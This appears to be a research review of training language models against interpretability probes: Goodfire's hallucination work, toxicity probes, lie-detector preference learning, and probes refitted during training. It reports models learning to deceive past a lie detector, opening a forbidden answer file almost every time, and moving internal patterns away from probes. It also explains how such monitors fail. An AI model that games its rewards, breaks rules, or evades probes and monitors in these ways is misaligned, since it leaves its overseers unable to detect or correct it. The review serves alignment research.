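A probe can also supply the reward that a model learns from. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for analysing neural networks, tried this in February 2026 to reduce hallucinations. They report a 58 per cent reduction when the trained model is used with probes that check its text during generation. On its own, the trained model made 10 per cent fewer false claims than the original.

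In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Software can check the answer to a math problem immediately, but checking a statement about someone's life takes an expert or a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for millions of outputs. Prasad and colleagues therefore used probes trained on fact-checks made in advance.

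### From a false claim to a reward

Suppose a model is writing about Seattle and claims that the Space Needle opened in 1974. (It opened in 1962.) The pipeline then has four steps:

1. A localisation probe marks the words that make up a checkable claim, here the date.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if this is at least 0.7.
3. The model reads a prompt that points out the flagged claim, and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
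4. Another probe scores the response. There is one probe for corrections and one for retractions, and each estimates the probability that the response succeeds.

During training, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The reward for a correction is the probe's probability $p$, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. A retraction earns less:

$$r = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p - \lambda,\; 0.1,\; 0.95),$$

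where "clip" applies the same limits. The number $\lambda$ goes up when more than 40 per cent of the responses are retractions and down when fewer are. Retractions need this handicap because they are easier, since the model only has to admit that it doesn't know.

The table shows four possible responses with invented probe scores and $\lambda = 0.1$. Training makes responses with a positive number in the last column more likely and the others less likely.

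| Response | Probe score | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the date to 1962 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| Withdraws the date 1974 as uncertain | 0.85 | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| "Corrects" the date to 1959 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Claims to correct the date but repeats 1974 | – | 0 | −0.40 |

The last response gets 0 because of a separate check, in which a copy of the original model judges whether each response is legible, is specific and does what it claims. Illegible responses get −0.2 and vague ones get 0, so the reward does not come entirely from the probes.

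The original model wrote about 77,000 long answers to provide training data for the probes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found roughly 5 million claims in them. Gemini searched the web and judged 65 per cent of the claims supported and 23 per cent unsupported, leaving the rest undecided. The original model then responded to the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded its corrections and retractions. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right thing. The probes are small neural networks that combine activations from many words, so they are more complex than the single directions used for steering.

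### Why the probes read a frozen copy

The model in training writes the response. The software then passes the text through a frozen copy of the original model, and the reward probes read the copy's activations, not those of the model in training.

If the probes had scored activations from the model being trained, the model could have increased its reward by writing "1959" as before while producing activations that the probes associate with good corrections. With a frozen copy, a given text always produces the same activations and therefore the same score, so the model can only increase its reward by writing something different. Prasad and colleagues chose this design to stop the model from learning to evade the probes. The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used against misalignment lacked this protection because it measured activations in the model they were training.

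A frozen copy does not prevent every kind of exploitation. If the probes overrated confident phrasing, for example, the model could learn to sound confident. The separate check on responses and a term in the objective that keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of an earlier version both limit this. The best evidence that the model learned more than how to raise its probe scores comes from Gemini, which graded the final responses using web search. By Gemini's count, the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17 to 52 per cent with training.

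### Dividing up the 58 per cent

The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Training ran for 360 steps, with 32,768 responses per step. The test used 999 new prompts about biography, medicine, law and academic citations, subjects that the training prompts also covered. For the headline result, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. Among the responses that took the most common action, the software kept the one with the highest probe score.

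The table divides the reduction into its parts, using averages over three random seeds.

| Condition | False claims left per answer | Further reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, answers left as written | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with its responses placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after subtracting the claims it resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest part comes from placing the responses in the text. Once an answer states that the Space Needle opened in 1962, the model continues from there and is less likely to add further errors that depend on 1974. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a correction in the text may also make the model more careful in general. The last 13 points come from resolving individual claims, after accounting for true claims that the model wrongly withdrew or changed.

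Much of this is possible without training. The next table shows the total percentage reduction when each model writes only one response per flagged claim. The figures for the original and reward-trained models are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Responses kept out of the text | Responses placed in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned on graded responses | 10 | 39 |
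| Trained with probe rewards | 31 | 57 |

The original model already reduced false claims by 31 per cent when monitored by the same probes. Training with probe rewards added about 25 percentage points to this reduction, whether or not the responses appeared in the text. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit comes from inserting any response, even one that is not very good. Inserting the original model's responses cut the number of new false claims by about a quarter, although those responses resolved only about a fifth of the claims they addressed.

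For comparison, the model in the middle row was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating responses from the graded data used to train the reward probes. It improved a little on the original model but did not make fewer false claims in ordinary writing. This comparison has only one run, and a higher learning rate often produced gibberish, so better settings might narrow the gap with reinforcement learning.

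Goodfire states in its marketing piece *Understand and debug your AI model* that it cut hallucinations by 58 per cent "by using interpretability to guide model training", but it does not mention that this reduction requires probes to run while the model writes. A customer who used the trained model alone would get a 10 per cent reduction.

### Retracting everything that is flagged

The detailed results also show how the model's responses changed during training. The first two columns of numbers cover false claims that the monitor caught, and the last covers true claims that it flagged by mistake. All the numbers are percentages. Each claim has one response, and the responses were kept out of the text.

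| Stage of training | False claims fixed | False claims properly retracted | True claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.2 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| After 60 steps | 2.6 | 50.3 | 5.4 |
| After 360 steps | 16.5 | 35.7 | 0.0 |

After 60 steps, the model resolved as many flagged claims as it did at the end, almost entirely by retracting them, but it still made as many false claims in ordinary writing as the original model. Over the remaining 300 steps, it learned to correct some claims instead of retracting them and to make fewer false claims in the first place. These are real improvements, but a model doesn't need a probe to learn to retract whatever the monitor flags, and that behavior might account for much of the gain in resolved claims. Instructing the original model to retract every flagged claim would be a valuable control.

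The last column shows that the trained model never maintained a true claim after the monitor flagged it. This drawback is unsurprising, because the training rewarded corrections and retractions but not maintaining a claim. It also makes the whole system depend on the monitor's accuracy.

With responses placed in the text, 85 per cent of the claims the monitor flagged were false (its precision), and it caught 56 per cent of all false claims (its recall). The other 44 per cent received no response. About one true claim per answer was flagged and then wrongly withdrawn or changed.

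Even a justified flag can lead to a bad retraction. In one published example, the model named the wrong conference for a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm, and then retracted both the conference and the algorithm. In another answer, it wrote that it had not heard of the court case it was asked to explain, then kept making claims about the case and retracting them. Prasad and colleagues found derailments like these in about 3 per cent of answers.

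### Effects on the rest of the model

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so it did not reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall. With responses placed in the text, the number fell to 59.1, too small a drop to explain why nearly half the false claims disappeared. Gemini also compared pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and preferred the trained model's in 50.9 per cent of cases. Goodfire has published answers from before and after training in an online viewer, but only for selected prompts.

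On ten standard benchmarks, most scores changed by less than a point. The largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU. Prasad and colleagues describe this as no degradation, which is roughly right, but some of the tests measured the model's ability poorly and could have missed some damage. In their setup, the original model scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark and 55.4 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while Google reported 83.8 and 85.7. They suggest that differences in prompting and in the software that extracts answers may be responsible.

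### Whether the activations mattered

To test whether the probes offered anything that the model could not report itself, the researchers asked Gemma to grade its own responses from 1 to 10. They took 256 responses to each claim from the untrained model and picked one using either the probes or these grades. Responses picked using the probes resolved 34 per cent of the flagged false claims, compared with 22 per cent for those picked using the grades and 17 per cent for a single response. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's own grades made the model hallucinate more.

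Prasad and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a good ranking of responses that the model can't express in words. The activations must contain some such information for the probes to work. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma as a judge had only a prompt. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same grades but given only the text. If it did equally well, the advantage would come from the labels rather than from the model's internals. Training on rewards from a probe fitted to shuffled grades would separately test how much of the improvement depends on the grades being right.

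Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons a model might write something false even though its activations indicate the error. Models also write fiction, so the model may not treat the task as recalling facts. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers because few developers could afford to check them. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write it. These are hypotheses, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

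### Does the probe still rank responses after training?

If the probes needed the frozen copy, anyone who uses the finished system would have to run two models. The researchers therefore tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to select from 32 responses per claim. The selected responses fixed 22.7 per cent of the flagged false claims when the probes read the original model's activations and 22.9 per cent when they read the trained model's. For proper retractions, the figures were 32.7 and 32.4 per cent. The probes worked about equally well on either model, so the frozen copy is unnecessary after training.

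In their post on the company's website, Prasad and colleagues conclude more broadly that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support this, because training did not reward the model for changing its representations. The probes that determined the reward read a frozen copy of the model, and training also kept the model close to earlier versions of itself. The result shows only that the activations did not drift enough to matter over 360 steps, not what would have happened if the probes had read the model being trained.

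The check was also fairly easy to pass. Using the probes to choose among 32 responses raised the share of claims resolved from 17 to 31 per cent in the original model, but only from 52 to 55 per cent in the trained one. Training had already made high-scoring responses common, so choosing among them made less difference.

### The same grader in training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims and responses used to train the probes, and it also graded the final test, using the same tools and largely the same prompts. The final test can therefore miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. Suppose Gemini tends to reject obscure but real court cases because a web search doesn't find them. The probes would learn to treat such cases as false, the rewards would teach the model to withdraw them, and Gemini would count each withdrawal as a success.

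Random mistakes are less of a concern, since they should affect the original and trained models about equally. To limit consistent mistakes, Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches. This was sensible, but it doesn't replace having people, or at least a different model, grade the final answers without knowing which system wrote them. The preference comparison has the same weakness, because Gemini was the judge there too.

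### What the probes saved

Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards from Gemini would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps. This is the fee for one web search on each of 9.8 million responses, at $35 per thousand searches. The probes cost $3,818 over the same steps, about a ninetieth as much, for 12.4 hours on 128 graphics processors. The website post gives a lower cost for the probes, about $2,500 for all 360 steps, so their exact cost is uncertain.

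Neither figure includes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. To produce them, Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, ten at a time, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same fee per request, the labels would cost roughly $58,000, making the saving in this experiment closer to sixfold. The saving would grow if the same probes were reused in further training runs. But the researchers point out that rewards from Gemini might be more accurate and so require fewer training steps.

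### Later work at Goodfire

Goodfire has since turned its methods into a product called Silico, which the company's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as a platform for finding and fixing faults in models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the price as $1,000 a month. Balsam says in the interview that Goodfire has replicated one of its methods, predictive data debugging, on two much larger models, Kimi K3 and GLM. That method examines what a dataset would teach a model, so the replication is not evidence that probe rewards work at that scale. The 58 per cent figure comes from one model of modest size, and a replication by another group with a different grader would be stronger support for it than further results from Goodfire.

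Balsam and the chief scientist, Tom McGrath, are more cautious in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* than in the company's advertising. They acknowledge that their techniques for guiding training are immature and probably unsuitable for today's most advanced models.

In November 2026 Goodfire announced a study that uses probes to discourage cheating. Booth (2026) described it for TIME in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*. The researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary rewards, the models learned to look almost every time. When the researchers lowered the reward if a probe detected cheating, the models almost never looked. The effect carried over to chess problems. Booth reports that a model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time, while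 one trained with it looked less than 1 per cent of the time.

These are Goodfire's own results, on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest. Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, has invested in Goodfire. The transfer to chess is still impressive, because a model that had only learned to leave one kind of file alone might well have cheated on a new task. However, Booth notes that penalising an internal pattern can also move it to another part of the network, where the probe no longer detects it.

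## Whether probes stay reliable when models are trained on them

A model trained to lower a probe's score may learn to evade the probe while keeping the unwanted trait, a risk already noted for penalties on internal features. This risk matters most for traits such as dishonesty, which are hard to see in a model's output, because developers have few other ways to check for them.

### Why training might spoil a probe

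The concern has four steps:

1. A probe detects a property, such as lying, through a pattern in the activations that accompanied lying in the probe's own training data.
2. Training on the probe's score rewards any change that lowers the score.
3. The score can fall while the model lies as often as before, because the pattern is not the same thing as lying.
4. A low score then no longer shows that the model is honest, so the developer has lost an independent check.

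In experiments, models have learned to evade a detector while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch. People disagree about how often this happens and whether a new probe would catch what the old one misses.

The damage can be mild. Suppose a probe gives honest answers scores of 0 and 1, gives lies 3 and 4, and raises an alarm above 2. If training lowers every score by 3, the lies score 0 and 1 and never set off the alarm. But the probe still ranks every lie above every honest answer, so its AUC is still 1, and moving the threshold to −1 makes the alarm work again. The damage would be much worse if no probe could separate lies from honest answers after training.

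Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, drew the strictest conclusion in 2025. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Mowshowitz's rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the tools that analyse that method. Mowshowitz calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. Byrnes also quotes a slightly weaker 2022 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In that statement, Yudkowsky does not say how much of each a given method produces.

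### Probes for toxic language

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured both effects on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. They chose toxicity because a text classifier can measure it from the model's output alone.

Their main experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply that a probe scored as least toxic became the preferred one, and the reply it scored as most toxic became the rejected one. Two other versions replaced the single probe with the average score of ten probes or with an ordinary text classifier.

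Before training, 23 per cent of replies were toxic. The table shows the results after training. Wehner and Fritz fitted the held-out probes before training but never used them to choose pairs. They fitted the new probes to the trained model's activations.

| Source of the pairs | Toxic replies (%) | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
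| One probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell and the probes kept working, including those used to choose the pairs. Surprisingly, probes were least accurate after training on the choices of the text classifier (top row), which never used activations. If this result holds up, following Mowshowitz's rule would not guarantee that probes stay reliable. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses, but they did not test this.

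The evidence is thin, however. Each condition had one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11 and 15 per cent amounts to only four replies. The classifier that chose pairs in the top row also measured toxicity at the end, which gave that method an advantage.

Their other experiment put the probe directly into the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments:

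$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h),$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text and $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe computes from the activation $h$. Imitation alone raised toxicity from 22 to 38 per cent, and with the penalty it still rose to 35 per cent. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 did not reliably help in a preliminary comparison.

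The single probe in the loss had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without a penalty. New probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order, as in the alarm example. But the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, so this is weak evidence that probes would stay reliable under a penalty that changed it substantially.

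### Lie detectors and the incentive to deceive

The toxicity experiment gave the model little incentive to fool the probe, because non-toxic replies are easy to find. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a harder case, in which a successful lie earns the highest reward.

They imagined a company whose cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a lie detector flags the lie. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one prompt, an app's records describe a fault that showed unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5 per cent of the data. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Simulated labellers usually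 chose the higher-scoring response, preferring an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time.

Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on these choices, using either DPO or GRPO. DPO trains the model on the fixed pairs. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own responses and a separate reward model, fitted to the labellers' choices, scores them.

With GRPO, the trained model lied far more often when the detector caught fewer of the lies in the dataset. When the detector caught 95 per cent of them, 8 per cent of the model's responses were lies. When it caught 57 per cent, 93 per cent of the responses were lies, and the detector missed nearly all of them. The model's lying rate changed sharply at a detection rate of roughly 70 to 75 per cent.

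A short calculation shows why that is worrying. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only when $t$ is below a third. A detector that catches 60 per cent of lies should therefore make indiscriminate lying unprofitable. Since the model lied anyway, it had presumably learned to favour the lies that the detector missed.

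DPO was much safer. With a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies, 15 per cent of the trained model's responses were deceptive, and the rate stayed below 25 per cent across the realistic range. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the lack of exploration, because a model that learns from fixed pairs cannot try its own lies and learn which ones succeed.

The other condition that favoured honesty was a strong KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward by $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a large $\beta$ brought deception close to zero, but about 90 per cent of responses were undetected lies when $\beta$ was small. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent of lies, $\beta$ mattered much less.

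The detector in these experiments always read the original model's activations, as Prasad and colleagues' reward probes did. The model being trained could still change its text, and here that was enough to evade the detector.

Even so, many of the deceptive model's lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms, and a developer would have to suspect the problem before lowering it.

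These results come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion weights, which their developers had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size, but a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception. They recommend using detectors that catch over 90 per cent of lies, and checking the result with monitors that weren't used in training.

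### Updating the probe during training

A probe could also change along with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares frozen probes with probes refitted after every training step. For a single probe, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for the activation at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $L_{\text{KL}}$ limits changes to ordinary answers. A positive score means harmful or dishonest, and the penalty disappears once every token scores −1 or less. Gradients pass through the probe into the model, so training has the most direct route to changing the activations without changing the behaviour.

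When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together, and the harmful ones had crossed the probe's fixed boundary. Updating the probes during training reduced harmfulness much further. Their directions turned by up to about 90 degrees, which shows how far out of date a frozen probe can become.

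Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer, while its general ability hardly changed.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. The table gives their AUC on held-out examples, using the best layer in each case.

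| Model and property | Before training | After training on single linear probes | After training on sets of 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes worked about as well even after the model was trained on frozen probes, although this training improved its behaviour much less. Being able to read a property with a probe is therefore no evidence that the model behaves better, so readability and behaviour have to be tested separately.

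These results answer the strictest version of the objection but leave some doubt about how useful the new probes would be as monitors. The examples in the table came from existing datasets, so the probes were tested on harmful or dishonest text that the trained model was reading. Detecting that model's own remaining lies could be harder. On the MASK questions, where honesty improved, a new probe's AUC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so the probe had little monitoring ability to lose.

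Despite their improved safety scores, the models almost never refused a harmful request outright. They often treated it as a request for something harmless or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. The probe could penalise a harmful answer but could not indicate what a good answer would be. The honesty training did not have this problem, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent.

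Repeatedly updating the probe trains the model against each new probe's way of reading the property, so a long run might leave the model with no representation that a simple probe can read. That did not happen here, but training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. When the researchers fitted a completely new probe after every step, some later layers became harder to read.

### Does the design change the risk?

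Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that studying how to use internals in training is reasonable, and the Zurich and Tübingen researchers agree. The case for this research is that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and experiments can settle whether measures based on internals break more easily than measures based on output. Training also puts less pressure on a probe when the model has an easy, acceptable way to lower the probe's score, which may be why probes did better in the toxicity experiment than when lying earned the highest reward.

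Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes a more ambitious approach, using interpretability to predict what a model would learn from each piece of training data and then intervening to change what it learns. Goodfire calls this a long-term aim and does not tie it to any one technique.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but thinks a different design could avoid the most obvious failure. His example is the human brain. In his account, people feel rewarded when they believe a friend is happy, so the reward depends on part of the brain's model of the world. But the reward changes what people want and does not directly change what they believe. If it did, people could learn to believe that a suffering friend was fine. Language models have no such separation between beliefs and desires. Byrnes later added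 that even the brain-like design would reinforce a way of avoiding the detector if the system happened to find one.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, makes a similar distinction for language models. If the probe's score is part of the loss, training computes how to change each activation to lower the score. If the score is part of the reward $r(y)$ for a response $y$, the usual update follows

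$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The reward enters only as a number that makes the whole response more or less likely. Nothing in the formula directs the model to write the same response with different activations, although the activations may still change as a side effect.

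The post also argues that training with an accurate probe mostly reinforces honest responses. If half of 320 responses cheat, and the probe catches 95 per cent of the cheating with no false alarms, then 160 honest responses and 8 cheating ones pass. But the 8 may receive higher rewards than the 160. Reinforcement learning can then make such cheating more common, as the GRPO experiments with weaker detectors suggest.

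A comment under the post ranks the designs from worst to best: gradients through the probe, a probe reward computed on the model in training, a probe reward computed on a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. Frozen probes failed when used in the loss, which fits this ranking, but updated probes succeeded, so even the worst-ranked design can work, at least briefly. None of these studies compared the designs on the same task. A reply in the discussion of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (February 2026) suggests that the field needs a general theory of which connections between interpretability and reward are safe.

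### Keeping some tools out of training

Critics of Goodfire's approach want developers to treat interpretability tools like a test set, which loses its value once a model has trained on it. Developers could still train on some probes if they kept other tools out of training and those tools didn't fail in the same way. The table compares this safeguard with the others.

| Safeguard | Main test so far | Remaining weakness |
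|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe in the loss | Failed to remove harmful behaviour, though new probes still worked | The model's activations can move past it |
| Frozen copy of the model for scoring | Worked for Prasad and colleagues, but did not prevent undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments | The model can change its text instead |
| Several probes | Better honesty in Qwen3-14B, but no lower toxicity in Gemma | Similar probes may share blind spots |
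| Probes updated during training | Better behaviour over 30 to 50 steps | Long runs are untested |
| New probes after training | Mostly as accurate as before | They need reliable labels for the trained model |
| Held-out probes | AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 after probe-based training on toxicity | They were the same kind of probe as those used in training |
| A different kind of tool, never used in training | No test in these experiments | Its independence is an assumption |

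Preventative steering, covered earlier, avoids the problem in a different way because it adds a fixed vector and does not reward a lower score.

Even a held-out tool exerts some pressure if developers discard every model that fails its test. Another comment under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* works this out. Suppose that each new model is sound with probability $p_a$, bad and detectable with probability $p_c$, or bad and undetectable with probability $p_u$. A company that keeps training new models until one passes ends up with a bad one with probability

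$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_c}.$$

If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is $0.1/0.7$, or about 14 per cent. Training on the tool would be better only if it left fewer than 14 per cent of models bad and undetectable. If training only made the detectable bad models undetectable, the figure would be 40 per cent.

A held-out tool is more useful if developers use it to find the cause of a fault. A further comment suggests monitoring a measure of cheating during training and stopping when it rises. Developers would then find and fix the tasks that rewarded cheating, and restart from an earlier version of the model. Because the measure is never part of the reward, training does not reward the model for evading it, though any form of cheating that the measure misses would remain.

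*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes keeping the version of the model from before it was trained on interpretability tools. It compares repeated rounds of this training to natural selection, in which bad behaviours that the tools detect die out and those they miss survive. Developers would therefore evaluate the old version, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. Evaluating the old version could reveal faults that the training only hid, but not faults that first appeared during it.
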